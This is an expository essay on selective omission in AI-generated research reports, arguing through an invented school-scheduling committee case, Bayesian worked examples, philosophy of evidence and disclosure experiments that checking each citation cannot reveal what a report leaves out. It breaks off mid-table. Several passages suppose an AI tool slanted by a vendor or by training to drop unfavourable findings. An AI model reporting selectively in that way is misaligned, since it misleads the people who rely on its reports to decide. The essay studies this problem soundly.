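# Selective omission in AI-supplied evidence whose every item can be checked

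## What can be checked in AI-supplied evidence

Selective omission means leaving relevant items out of a report in a way that shifts the conclusion readers draw, whether or not anyone intends the shift. People have long worried about it in lawyers' briefs, lobbyists' papers and company accounts. The same concern now applies to AI research tools, which search for sources on a question, select some of them and write a report with a citation for each claim. When a committee or board uses such a report as common evidence for a decision, any member can open a citation and see whether it is accurate. Checking each citation this way doesn't establish whether together they give a fair picture of the evidence.

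In an invented case, a school district's committee must decide whether to start secondary school an hour later. Its members have one evening and no research staff, so they ask an AI tool for the evidence. The tool's report cites six findings, including that pupils slept longer in one district that made the change and that attendance rose in another. All six are accurate and favour the later start. But the committee does not know that there are twenty relevant findings, of roughly equal weight. Eight favour the later start and twelve count against it (bus costs, lost hours for after-school jobs, trouble for parents who leave early for work). These twenty form the evidence pool, meaning all the relevant evidence from which the report's items came, reported or not.

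### Checking a fact and checking a node

An item check tests one cited fact, or one node of an argument map, against its source. Suppose one line of the committee's report reads "A later start raised attendance by four percentage points" and cites a study. A member checking this line first has to find the study. This step catches references to nonexistent papers, which language models sometimes produce. She then confirms that the title, authors and date match the reference and that the journal has not retracted the paper.

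Then she finds the passage and compares the wording. She checks whether the figure is four, whether it is in percentage points or per cent, which pupils it covers, and over what period.

The last step is to judge whether the source supports the claim, which takes more thought than the earlier steps. Perhaps attendance was four points higher in the year after the change, but the study covered a single district that opened a new bus route that same year. The number matches, but "raised" claims that the change caused the increase, and the study only compares attendance before and after. A careful checker would record partial support and ask for weaker wording. Two competent checkers can disagree about this judgment, though they rarely disagree about whether a paper exists. For the committee's report, we assume that all six findings pass every step.

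An argument map presents similar material as a diagram in which nodes are claims and links show which claims support or attack others. The committee's map would have "The district should start school an hour later" at the top. A supporting node below it might be "Pupils will sleep longer", backed by two cited findings, and an attacking node might be "Bus costs will rise".

A node at the bottom of the map is a cited fact, and a member checks it as described above. A node higher up has no document to open, so the nodes beneath it serve as its source. The member assumes they are true and asks whether they make the claim above them more probable, or less probable if the link is an attack. This often reveals a missing premise. For example, if the evidence is that pupils in two other districts slept longer and the claim is about pupils in this one, the step between them assumes that the two groups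 are alike. The member also compares wording between levels, since "sleep longer" near the bottom can become "be healthier" further up with no node connecting the two. The map also lets members split the work, with one person to a branch.

### Why checkable output appeals

Much of the interest in such tools comes from people who want AI to help groups reason and coordinate. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes tools that trace where claims come from, brief decision-makers, or help large groups find agreement. The series is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Supporters hope such tools will help people make fewer avoidable mistakes while AI develops quickly.

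The difficulty is trust. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes an AI arbitrator for disputes but concedes that the full version needs a level of fairness and neutrality that nobody can attain today. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* ("epistemics" here covers how people work out what is true) warns that a mediocre or slanted tool that arrives early could be hard to displace, because people adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others have adopted.

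A group may be able to use a tool it does not trust if checking the tool's answers takes less work than producing them. For example, finding two prime factors of a very large number can be extremely hard, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying the numbers, whatever the motives of the person who supplied them.

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden wanted people to become more sceptical of unsupported AI statements while still being able to believe those backed by a "spot-checked decomposed argument". In such an argument, the conclusion is broken into small claims that a person can judge one at a time, and only a sample of those claims is tested. Finnveden placed the idea within scalable oversight, the research field that looks for ways people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not easily judge unaided.

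Sampling reduces the work of checking further. If one in ten nodes of a large argument map is false, a group that checks twenty nodes at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one false node (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88), with a small part of the labour of building the map. If the tool's maker cannot predict which nodes the group will pick, it has a reason to get all of them right.

AI can also do some of the checking. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter argued that most of the work of collective reasoning is checking and good secondary research, and that AI helps mainly by supplying more clerical labour for it. Besides item checks such as tracing where a claim came from, his list of that labour includes gathering the best arguments for and against.

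Checking evidence with a language model costs money. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) estimates the cost of software that annotates everything a person reads. It assumes thirty pages an hour, twenty sentences a page and five calls to a language model per sentence, at 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a call. An hour of reading would therefore use three million tokens and cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Most individuals would not pay this for everything they read. A committee checking six citations would need only a small fraction of that amount, and *Design Sketches* identifies high-stakes texts and texts with many readers as worth the expense.

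### What the proposals would test

Several of the 2025 sketches are strictly item checks. The cite-checker is a button that shows a claim beside the passage it cites and assesses whether the two agree. Provenance tracing follows a claim back through the chain of citations to the original data, scores the reliability of each link, and looks for circular citations. A "pedantic mode" for AI systems would extract every claim that a careful reader could attribute to the system's answer and score each one against sources. All of these start from a statement that somebody has made and work backwards.

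Rhetoric highlighting would mostly check individual items, underlining loaded language, unsupported claims and misrepresented citations as a person reads. It would also address some omissions. Forethought's list of faults includes selective quoting, which leaves out part of a cited source, and a checker can catch this by reading the rest of that source. The sketch also has the software retrieve "other key background context", which takes it beyond the cited works.

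Two other ideas in the same document address omissions more directly. Community notes, which began on the social network X, attach context to a misleading post when readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. Forethought would extend them to the whole internet. A note can supply a fact that a post left out. But content has to look questionable to trigger a note, and six accurate findings about school hours may not look questionable to anyone.

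The other is "thoroughness", one of the qualities on which Forethought proposes to evaluate AI systems. When a user is searching, a thorough system would return extensive and diverse results. When the user wants a summary, it would show editorial balance and include representative points, within the limits of a short text. Of everything in the document, this comes closest to testing the committee's report as a whole, but it is less developed than the proposals around it. Forethought gives a procedure for pedantic mode (extract the claims, score each against sources), but for thoroughness it describes good output without giving a method for establishing which points a given summary should have contained.

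In "deep briefing", the sketch in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) closest to the committee's situation, an AI chief of staff would almost instantly compile a decision brief that would take a team of analysts days. At one stage, it would identify key uncertainties and gaps in the information, fill those it easily could, and otherwise include "find out more" among the options. Forethought considers it essential that the system gather all the key relevant information, but lists this as one of two big obstacles because much of the information in real decisions is hard to put into words. In Forethought's related sketch of AI facilitation for groups, the system would interview participants privately and identify who is most likely to know something that would change the group's understanding, so it would look for missing information among the members as well as in the literature.

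In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe that tests of how AI agents verify information still focus largely on whether the retrieved text supports the claims and whether the citations are correct. They propose that an agent should also disclose, on request, the criteria it used to vet its evidence, the weight it gave to conflicting items and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.

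### Completeness, balance and the claim

"Thoroughness" can mean completeness or balance, and a report can have one without the other. A report is complete if it leaves out no item important to the conclusion, and balanced if its items favour each side about as much as the evidence pool does. The committee's report lacks balance because it has six findings for the later start and none against, while the pool splits eight to twelve.

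Suppose a different report cites two findings for the later start and four against, which is close to the proportions of the pool. Suppose also that the findings differ in weight, and that the fourteen unreported ones include two very large ones: a steep fall in car crashes among teenage drivers, and an equally large harm to pupils whose parents cannot take them to school at the later hour. These two offset each other, so leaving both out does not favor either side, and the report is balanced but incomplete. The omission makes the decision look minor when a great deal is at stake. It also hides an option that the committee might well have preferred, such as a later start with supervised early opening.

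The reverse is also possible. Suppose only three of the twenty findings are weighty enough to change the decision on their own, two for the later start and one against. A report that cites those three and three minor findings in favour is complete, because it omits nothing that matters individually, but five of its six items favour the later start. Eleven of the fourteen findings it leaves out count against a later start, each a cost too small to change any member's vote, though together they might change several.

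The claim has three parts. Checking each item in a report cannot reveal what the report leaves out. Accurate but selected evidence can steer a group towards a conclusion that the whole pool of evidence would not support. And a completeness check, which is any test for missing important items, takes about as much work as regeneration, which is searching and judging the pool again independently of the first report.

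Any of the three parts of this claim can be false while the others are true. Readers who know that they are looking at a selection might discount it. Accurate but selected evidence would then steer nobody, even if checking each item still left the gaps hidden. An easy and reliable way to find gaps would refute only the last part, that finding them takes a lot of effort. That part matters most in practice, because checkable output was attractive for letting a group do without trust, with much less effort than the original work required.

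### Slant and failure to find

The committee may have received its six findings because somebody wanted that result, though other explanations are possible. Forethought describes how an actor with an agenda could build a reasoning aid that appears neutral and shape it to manipulate its users. In the school case, a vendor that sells scheduling software for later starts might have instructed the tool to prefer favourable studies.

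Slant can also enter through training, without any such plan. Writing about AI help with conceptual research, where correct answers are hard to verify, Forethought warns that a training process that rewards outputs people find helpful could optimise for persuasiveness. In its essay on how AI might improve or damage public reasoning, Forethought imagines a company that trains a system on something like its own profits without recognising the bias this could produce. These cases are hypothetical, but Marchal and colleagues cite studies that found political, cultural and other biases in model outputs, and they trace such biases to various stages of development. If the people who rated the practice reports from the committee's tool merely preferred clear answers to muddled ones, the tool would tend to omit findings that muddle the answer.

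The tool may also have failed to find the other fourteen. Marchal and colleagues note that current models have limited ability to retrieve information from proprietary or specialised systems. Such a failure may favour one side, though it need not. If the studies of sleep and attendance are in open journals while the bus costs are in the district's own contracts, a search of the public web will return mostly reasons to start later, even if the tool reports everything it finds.

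## Why checking every item does not show what is missing

A member of the school committee can confirm that a study reports a four-point rise in attendance by finding the sentence in the study, whatever other researchers have found about school hours. Confirming that the report leaves out nothing important is different, because that claim covers every finding in the evidence pool, including those she has never heard of. She cannot establish it from the reported items, however many there are, although one important omission, such as a study of bus costs that a colleague remembers, is enough to refute it.

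If the six findings that the AI tool reported were the only ones, the report would be complete. In fact, fourteen more exist. The six cited studies are the same in both cases, so any test that uses only the report and the passages it cites gives the same result. The committee therefore cannot use that result to tell which case it is in. Even a checker who never makes a mistake would pass all six items either way.

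In practice, a member who is checking items can sometimes find signs of what is missing. A cited study may discuss contrary work in its introduction, which can give her a lead if she reads past the cited passage. She may also be able to compare the report with an independent list of the pool, such as the district's register of its own bus contracts. In both cases she has gone beyond checking items and begun to look at the pool itself, in whole or by sample.

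### One report, three probabilities

Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a probability, gives a measure of how much the missing findings can matter. In the rule's simplest form, a reader multiplies the odds she gave a hypothesis before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

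Suppose the committee initially gives the later start a 50% chance of working for the district, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that the twenty findings are independent, and that each has a 0.6 probability of being favourable if the policy works and a 0.4 probability if it does not. A favourable finding then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. An unfavourable one has a ratio of 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, so a favourable and an unfavourable finding cancel out.

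Someone who reads the whole pool sees eight favourable findings and twelve unfavourable ones. The eight favourable findings cancel eight of the unfavourable ones, which leaves four unfavourable findings and a likelihood ratio of (2/3)⁴ = 16/81. The odds that the policy works are then 16 to 81, a probability of 16/97, or about 16%.

A reader who takes the tool's report at face value sees six favourable findings and nothing else. Her likelihood ratio is 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4, and her probability is 11.4/12.4, or about 92%.

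Now suppose a reader knows that the pool holds twenty findings and that the tool reports six favourable ones whenever it can find six. She learns from the report only that at least six of the twenty are favourable, assuming that the tool's choice among the favourable findings carries no further information. If p is the chance that any one finding is favourable, the chance that exactly k of the twenty are is C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k findings from twenty. Adding this up from k = 6 to k = 20 gives the chance of such a report, which is 0.998 if the policy works (p = 0.6) and 0.874 if it does not (p = 0.4). The likelihood ratio is 0.998/0.874 ≈ 1.14, and the probability that the policy works is 1.14/2.14, or about 53%.

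All six findings pass every item check in each of these readings. Since this tool reports only true findings, the chance of six passes is 100% whether or not the policy works, so the likelihood ratio of the passes is 1. The passes show that the tool did not invent any findings, but all three calculations already exclude that possibility, so the probabilities remain 16%, 92% and 53%.

For a reader who knows the tool's rule, the answer depends heavily on the size of the pool:

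| Findings in the pool | Chance of at least six favourable if the policy works | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the policy works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.004 | 11.4 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.633 | 0.166 | 3.8 | 79% |
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.874 | 1.14 | 53% |
| 40 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 1.00 | 50% |

The report looks the same in every row, so even a careful reader who takes it at face value gets the top row right and all the others wrong. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) presents an economic model of advocates who choose what to show a decision-maker. It proves that, in this model, a perfect Bayesian would read the evidence at face value if she wrongly believed that the choice of what to show had nothing to do with the evidence. With the right beliefs, she would account for how likely the advocates were to disclose or withhold evidence.

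Those probabilities are hard to obtain. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models a receiver who does not know how much data the sender holds. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the receiver sees neither how many additional experiments the sender ran nor what the undisclosed ones showed. Experiments are needed to find out how real readers cope with this uncertainty.

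Even the reader who lowers her estimate to 53% is still well above the 16% that the whole pool supports. Her correction removes unjustified confidence, but it doesn't give her the twelve findings against the later start. If the committee adopts any policy that is more likely than not to work, she will vote for the later start, while a colleague who has read the whole pool will vote against it.

### The clever arguer

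Users of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, usually call such material filtered evidence, which the forum's entry *Filtered Evidence* defines as evidence selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, posed the problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) with a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer cannot legally say anything false, but he can leave out things he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds do carry more often than empty ones. If the buyer must give each true sign its ordinary weight, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe whatever he likes.

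Yudkowsky answers that the buyer has learned both the fact about the stamp and that this speaker, following some rule for what to mention, chose to mention it. He says she should weigh the two together.

He illustrates the point with the Monty Hall problem. One of three doors hides a prize. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, she should switch to door 3, which has a two-thirds chance of hiding the prize. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the prize. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, she should stay. Everyone in the studio can see that room 2 is empty, but this does not tell them which rule the host follows.

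In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), Zack M. Davis calculates the probabilities for another of Yudkowsky's examples. A coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads, landing heads two-thirds of the time, or towards tails, landing heads one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. If the speaker would have reported those three flips whatever they showed, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.89. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 0.06. Davis concludes that the selection never misleads a Bayesian who knows the reporting rule, but one who is mistaken about the rule can reach a badly wrong conclusion.

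Too much suspicion can also cause such a mistake. Suppose a committee member believes that the tool lists every favourable finding it has. If it lists six, she would infer that the other fourteen are unfavourable, which gives a likelihood ratio of (2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.04 and a probability of about 4%. The real pool has eight favourable findings, which gives a probability of 16%.

A reader who is "never misled" can still lean towards the wrong answer in a particular case. The reader at 53% is well calibrated, because the policy would work about 53% of the time over many decisions in which she has just this information. But in this district the policy does not work, and she thinks it slightly more likely than not that it will.

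As a partial remedy, Davis proposes that speakers tell listeners how they filter, so that listeners can correct for it. Marchal and colleagues want AI agents to disclose the criteria they used to vet their evidence, which would partly do this. The disclosure would have to include the rule for leaving things out and some idea of how much there was to leave out, since the 53% depends on both.

dkl9 (2023) argues in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that a convincing case is some evidence even when its conclusion was fixed in advance, because a convincing case is harder to make for a false claim than for a true one. This is a reply to readers who conclude that a case built this way is no evidence at all.

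The committee's figures support this, but only barely. The tool would have failed to find six favourable findings about 13% of the time if the policy did not work, and almost never if it did. That difference accounts for the entire rise in the probability that the policy works, from 50% to 53%. A failure would have been far more informative than the success was, because it would have lowered that probability to about 1%.

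The easier the case was to make, the weaker the evidence is. Suppose the tool presented twelve favourable findings from a pool of twenty whenever it could. It would succeed 60% of the time if the policy works and only 6% if it does not, so a reader who allowed fully for its bias would still become about 91% confident that the policy works. That tool would have failed with the committee's pool. The reply from dkl9 therefore holds best when the reader knows what someone arguing for a false claim could have produced, and a committee that has never seen the pool has little idea of that.

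Yudkowsky warns against the opposite abuse, dismissing any unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who already knows the strongest points on her own side has no reason to suppose that the speaker is hiding more of them, so she has to take the new facts seriously. Suppose one member has read twelve of the twenty studies before the meeting, and all twelve happened to be unfavourable. She puts the probability that the policy works at less than 1%. The tool's six favourable findings must come from the eight studies she has not read, and six or more favourable results out of eight are about 6.3 times as likely if the policy works as if it does not. Her probability should rise to nearly 5%. She is still against the policy, but the report is much stronger evidence for her (a ratio of 6.3) than for her colleagues (1.14), because she knows the six findings had to come from eight studies rather than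 twenty.

A second arguer on the other side might supply evidence that the first leaves out. Yudkowsky notes that courts work on the theory that one side or the other has a motive to present each piece of evidence, so the court sees all of it. He thinks two opposed arguers are almost as good as one honest inquirer when there are only two boxes to choose between, but much less so for questions with many sides.

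In the committee's example, both sides must also be free to present everything they have. Suppose a second tool reports six unfavourable findings whenever it can. From the two reports, the committee learns that the pool has at least six findings of each kind, which by symmetry is equally likely whether or not the policy works. The twelve citations, though accurate, would therefore leave the committee at its starting estimate of 50%.

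### How hard the correction can be

Calculating the 53% took two sums that a spreadsheet can do. In general, correcting for a filter means reasoning about the process that chose the facts, and Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that this can be extremely difficult to compute. Demski claims that the difficulty remains even when the speaker follows a rule so simple that the listener can predict the next statement, so the complexity of human speakers can't fully explain it.

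The argument makes three assumptions about the listener. She gives a nonzero probability to the speaker working through any given list of statements that a computer program could generate. She trusts the speaker not to lie, so she becomes certain of X once the speaker claims it. And her beliefs are minimally consistent, meaning that her probabilities for X and not-X never add up to more than 1.

These modest assumptions cause trouble when a speaker recites the theorems of arithmetic one after another. A short program can generate the theorems in order, so the listener can predict what comes next. After hearing enough of them, she is more than 50% sure that the recitation will cover every theorem. She believes whatever this speaker claims, so she must already give each theorem, including those still to come, a probability above one half. By the consistency assumption, she must then give every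 statement that arithmetic can refute a probability below one half. Her beliefs would therefore sort the provable statements from the refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for all statements, so no program can compute her beliefs.

This rules out a method that would correct for any honest speaker on any subject. It does not rule out correcting for a particular speaker, such as the committee's tool, which picks from a finite pool by a short rule. An AI research tool in actual use falls somewhere between these cases. It can be asked about any subject, and the rule by which it picks six findings depends on a search engine, a language model's training and the wording of the question. The committee faces a more ordinary obstacle than Demski's, which is that it can't calculate a correction because it doesn't know its tool's rule.

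### The requirement of total evidence

Philosophers of science have long had a principle against relying on selected evidence. The philosopher and logician Rudolf Carnap held that anyone applying inductive logic must judge a hypothesis by all the relevant evidence available. He called this the requirement of total evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* traces the statement to a 1950 work.

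Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, needed the principle to resolve a puzzle: two statistical arguments can have true premises and be sound in form, yet make opposite conclusions nearly certain. In one of his examples, an individual belongs to a class in which 99.99% have some property and to another in which 0.01% have it. Used alone, the first fact justifies great confidence that the individual has the property, and the second justifies great confidence that the individual lacks it.

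The committee's pool can produce the same conflict between two reports whose items are all true. Taken at face value, a report of all eight favourable findings gives 96%, and a report of all twelve unfavourable ones gives less than 1%.

Hempel answers that a rational person does not rest a decision on evidence she knows to be "selectively biased". She may work from part of the evidence only if the rest is irrelevant, meaning that adding it would not change the probability. If h is the hypothesis, e₁ the part she uses and e₂ the remainder, then c(h, e₁ and e₂) must equal c(h, e₁), where c is the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. For the committee, the probability is 92% given e₁ alone and 16% given both e₁ and e₂. This condition allows short reports, but only someone who has seen e₂ can tell whether a given report meets it.

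Balance alone isn't enough either. Suppose the tool had reported four favourable findings and six unfavourable, in proportion to the pool. The four favourable findings cancel four of the unfavourable ones, leaving two, and a reader who takes the ten at face value arrives at 31%. This is about twice the correct figure, because half of a body of evidence carries less weight than the whole. A report of two favourable and six unfavourable findings would give the correct 16%, but would make the research look more one-sided than it is. A short report can avoid both faults by stating that eight of the twenty findings in the pool are favourable, but checking the listed items will not verify that count.

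The requirement covers only the evidence available to the person deciding. For the committee, that includes both the six findings and its knowledge that a tool chose them, so ignoring the tool's role would breach the requirement. If the committee knows the tool's rule and the size of the pool, taking the selection into account brings it from 92% down towards 53%. The requirement doesn't oblige anyone to look for the other fourteen findings. Whether to do so depends on what the search would require and how much is at stake.

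Hempel also treats the requirement as a rule for applying inductive logic rather than a part of the logic itself. Inductive logic deals with how strongly one set of statements supports another, and a person can judge that correctly while ignoring everything else she knows. Someone checking a node of an argument map makes this kind of judgment. She asks whether the nodes below support the claim above, and she can answer correctly without knowing what else bears on the claim.

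### One more node on the map

An argument map has room for objections, so it might seem better protected against selective omission than a list of findings. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gives the standard mathematical treatment of how objections determine which claims a reader may accept. Its framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that records which arguments attack which, and it takes no account of what the arguments contain.

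A set of arguments defends argument A if every attacker of A is attacked by some member of the set. A sceptical reader should first accept the arguments that nothing attacks, then keep adding whatever the accepted set defends until there is nothing new to add. Dung calls the resulting set the grounded extension.

Let A be the argument that the district should start school later because pupils will sleep longer. If the map contains only A, nothing attacks it, so the reader accepts it. Suppose we add B, the argument that the district cannot pay for the extra buses. B attacks A and nothing attacks B, so the reader accepts B and rejects A. Suppose we then add C, the argument that the state reimburses districts for buses when they change their hours. Nothing attacks C, so the reader accepts it. C defends A by attacking B, so the reader rejects B and accepts A again.

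| Arguments on the map | Attacks | What the reader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | A |
| A, B | B on A | B |
| A, B, C | B on A, C on B | A and C |

A fourth argument, that the state's scheme closed last year, would defeat A again. In a chain like this one, A stands only when the number of arguments is odd. A has not changed, and a member who checked its wording and sources at each stage would have passed it each time.

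Dung introduces the idea with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that talks are impossible because the other's government does not recognise his. The second replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise his either. Each argument attacks the other, and a sceptical reader accepts neither. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist one, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, he wins. Dung takes the principle from an old saying that the person who has the last word laughs best, so whoever decides where an argument map ends also decides which side wins.

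A map can therefore mislead while appearing generous to the other side. An AI tool might include five objections to the later start, each with an accurate reply, and leave out a sixth that has no reply. The map would show A surviving every objection. A reader would see plenty of objections and, on checking the nodes, find them all correct.

Some omissions are harmless. If C, the answer to B, is already on the map, adding B changes nothing for A. The framework treats an attack as all or nothing, which suits "the district cannot pay for the buses" better than "bus costs would rise by 3%". Most of the committee's twelve unfavourable findings are of the second sort, and their effect is cumulative, as in the calculation with Bayes' rule. The framework therefore proves that one missing node can reverse a conclusion, but it does not show how often this happens on real maps.

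### Where item checks are enough

Omitted evidence cannot weaken a valid deductive argument. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, whatever other facts turn up. Hempel makes the point in terms of probability. Given the premises, the conclusion has a probability of 1, and it remains 1 when any other part of the total evidence is added, so the argument automatically meets the requirement of total evidence.

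For example, suppose the proposed timetable needs 46 buses on the road at once, and the district has 40 and can't get more. Then the district can't run the timetable. A member who has checked the premises and the subtraction has nothing left to check on this point, and can ignore the findings on sleep and attendance when deciding it. The factoring example works for the same reason. Multiplying the two factors is a complete proof, and no undisclosed fact about the number could invalidate it.

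The immunity covers only the step from premises to conclusion. The premises themselves may rest on evidence of the ordinary kind, and Hempel notes that fuller evidence can strongly disconfirm the premises of an explanation that earlier evidence supported well. In the bus example, the number 40 is easy to verify, but to verify "no means of getting more" the committee would have to find out about every hire firm and every neighbouring district.

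Checking each item is also enough for some questions that need no long proof. If the committee asks whether any district of its size has moved to a later start, one sound citation is enough to answer it. One documented exception is enough to refute the claim that no district has ever made the change without losing bus drivers. In both cases, the rest of the pool doesn't matter. But the answer to "Should we start school later?" depends on how the reasons add up.

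An author could recast the committee's report as a deductively valid argument. Its premises would be the six findings, a rule for deciding once all the important findings are in, and a statement that the report omits nothing important. On an argument map, each premise would be a node at the bottom. A reader could open a study to check each of the six findings, but there would be no study to open for the premise that nothing important is missing.

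## Whether readers correct for selection: disclosure models and laboratory tests

A reader who cannot confirm that a report is complete can still protect herself by assuming the worst about whatever it leaves out. If the school committee's report does not mention bus costs, she assumes they are ruinous. If all readers did this, and everyone who supplied evidence knew it, suppliers would gain nothing by leaving out a bad finding, because readers would already have assumed something at least as bad. Economists have a theorem to this effect, and it is the most serious challenge to the idea that accurate but selected evidence can steer a group.

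### Why silence should not pay

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument that economists call unravelling. It assumes that a sender has information he can prove but can't fake, and that the receiver knows all this. In a laboratory version, the sender draws a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either shows it to the receiver or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is to the number, while the sender earns more the higher the guess is.

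Suppose every sender stays silent. The receiver's best guess is then the average, 3, so senders with a 4 or a 5 do better by showing their numbers. Only senders with a 1, 2 or 3 now stay silent, and their numbers average 2, so a sender with a 3 would rather show it than have the receiver guess 2. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a sender with a 2 shows it as well. Only a sender with a 1 has no reason to show it, so the receiver guesses 1 when she sees no number, and she ends up knowing the number in every case.

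If research reports worked this way, the committee would have little reason to worry about omissions. A scheduling software vendor with a good study of bus costs would publish it, and a vendor with a middling study would publish that too, to avoid the suspicion that it had a bad one. If a report had no bus study, the committee would infer that the costs were as high as they could be. Item checks would stop the vendor from faking the evidence it showed, and the committee's suspicion of gaps would push it to disclose the rest.

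### Where the argument breaks for an AI report

The receiver in this game knows the sender has seen a number, but the committee does not know what its tool found. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop early when receivers are unsure whether the sender has any information.

Suppose the sender sees the number only half the time, and otherwise knows no more than the receiver. If senders who see a 1 or a 2 hide it, the sender is uninformed with probability 0.5 and hiding a number with probability 0.2. The receiver's best guess after silence is (0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5)/0.7 ≈ 2.6. A sender with a 3 still shows it, because 3 is higher than 2.6, but senders with a 1 or a 2 keep hiding it. The receiver reasons correctly and her guess is right on average, but it is too high whenever the sender is hiding a number.

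How much stays hidden depends on how often senders are uninformed. If the sender sees the number nine times out of ten, the best guess after silence falls to about 1.7, and only a 1 stays hidden. Likewise, when the committee's report says nothing about car crashes among teenagers, the AI tool may have found a damaging study and dropped it, searched badly, or found that nobody has studied the question. The more often tools miss things innocently, the less suspicion any one gap deserves, and the less a vendor risks by leaving something out on purpose.

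A length limit also makes omissions hard to interpret, even if the reader knows exactly how much the sender holds. A tool that may list only six of twenty findings has to leave out fourteen, however fair it is, so the omissions alone don't show bias, and the reader has to question how the six were chosen.

### The number game in the laboratory

Disclosure does not fully unravel even in the game where the theorem applies. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw*, had 120 students at the University of Maryland play it for fifty rounds without feedback. In the half of the students who played with one number, senders showed a 5 about 95% of the time and a 3 about 73% of the time, but a 2 only 29% of the time and a 1 only 6%. When receivers saw nothing, they guessed 2.25 on average, but the disclosure rates imply that the hidden numbers averaged about 1.8. Receivers were somewhat suspicious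 of silence but still guessed too high, so a sender with a 1 or a 2 gained by hiding it.

The other half played with two numbers, and each sender could show both, one or neither. Farina and Leccese expected this to make receivers warier. For example, an investor who hears about a firm's sales in New York but not in Boston has a clear reason to wonder about Boston.

Senders expected the same, predicting an average guess of 1.97 for a number hidden along with its partner and 1.75 for one hidden while its partner was shown. They also disclosed low numbers (1s and 2s) 33% of the time, compared with 17% for senders in the one-number game. But the receivers did not become warier. Their average guess for a hidden number rose to 2.58, while the hidden numbers averaged about 1.9.

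Senders showed exactly one of their two numbers in 37% of rounds, and in 87% of those rounds the number they hid was no higher than the one they showed. A report that documents sleep and attendance but leaves out buses has the same form. In this experiment, at least, seeing one item disclosed did not prompt readers to ask why the other was missing.

### Choosing from a larger pool

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model and a large experiment to study a problem closer to the committee's. A sender knows the true state of the world and holds N independent signals about it. He can prove each signal but may show at most K. The receiver knows N and K, sees the signals he shows and chooses an action. She wants the action to match the state, while he wants it as high as possible whatever the state is.

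The model has an equilibrium in which the sender shows his K best signals and the receiver reads them as the best K out of N. If those K include the lowest possible signal, the sender may hide it, because the receiver will assume it anyway. If N equals K, he cannot select which signals to show and can only conceal. If N is much larger than K, he can show K good signals and has little reason to conceal. Farina and colleagues could measure selection and concealment separately by varying N and K.

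In the experiment, the state is the colour of an urn, red or yellow with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls carry the letter A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. In the yellow urn, the proportions are 10% A, 20% B, 25% C and 45% D. The sender sees the colour and N random balls, and shows the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then states the probability that the urn is red. Her chance of winning a prize rises with her accuracy, and the sender's pay rises with the probability she states.

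Bayes' rule gives the correct answer for a receiver whose sender always shows his best balls:

| Balls shown | No larger pool to choose from | Pool of 10 | Pool of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A | 82% | 60% | 50% |
| Three As | 99% | 93% | 53% |

Three As are close to proof that the urn isn't yellow when the sender had only three balls. They are almost no evidence when the sender had fifty, because a yellow urn yields at least three As in fifty balls 89% of the time.

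A larger pool can also turn weak evidence for a red urn into strong evidence against it. A single B, when it is the only ball the sender has, makes red slightly more likely than yellow (56%). If B is the best of ten balls, none of the ten was an A, and the probability of red falls below 1%. Farina and colleagues call this the revelation effect. It counteracts the more familiar effect, that a larger pool lets senders with a yellow urn imitate those with a red one. With three balls to show, the theory predicts that messages become more informative as the pool grows from three to ten, and much less informative at fifty.

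Farina and colleagues recruited 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. Each took part in one of six treatments, with K set at 1 or 3 and N at K, 10 or 50. Each student stayed a sender or a receiver for thirty rounds and learned after every round what the sender had held and the urn's colour. The results come from the last fifteen rounds, after people had time to learn.

| Balls the sender may show | Pool | Share of the quota used | Average grade of the message | Receivers' guesses too high by (points) | Correlation of guess with colour | Correlation if receivers had responded optimally |
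|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 2.31 | 6.6 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 3.63 | 11.7 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
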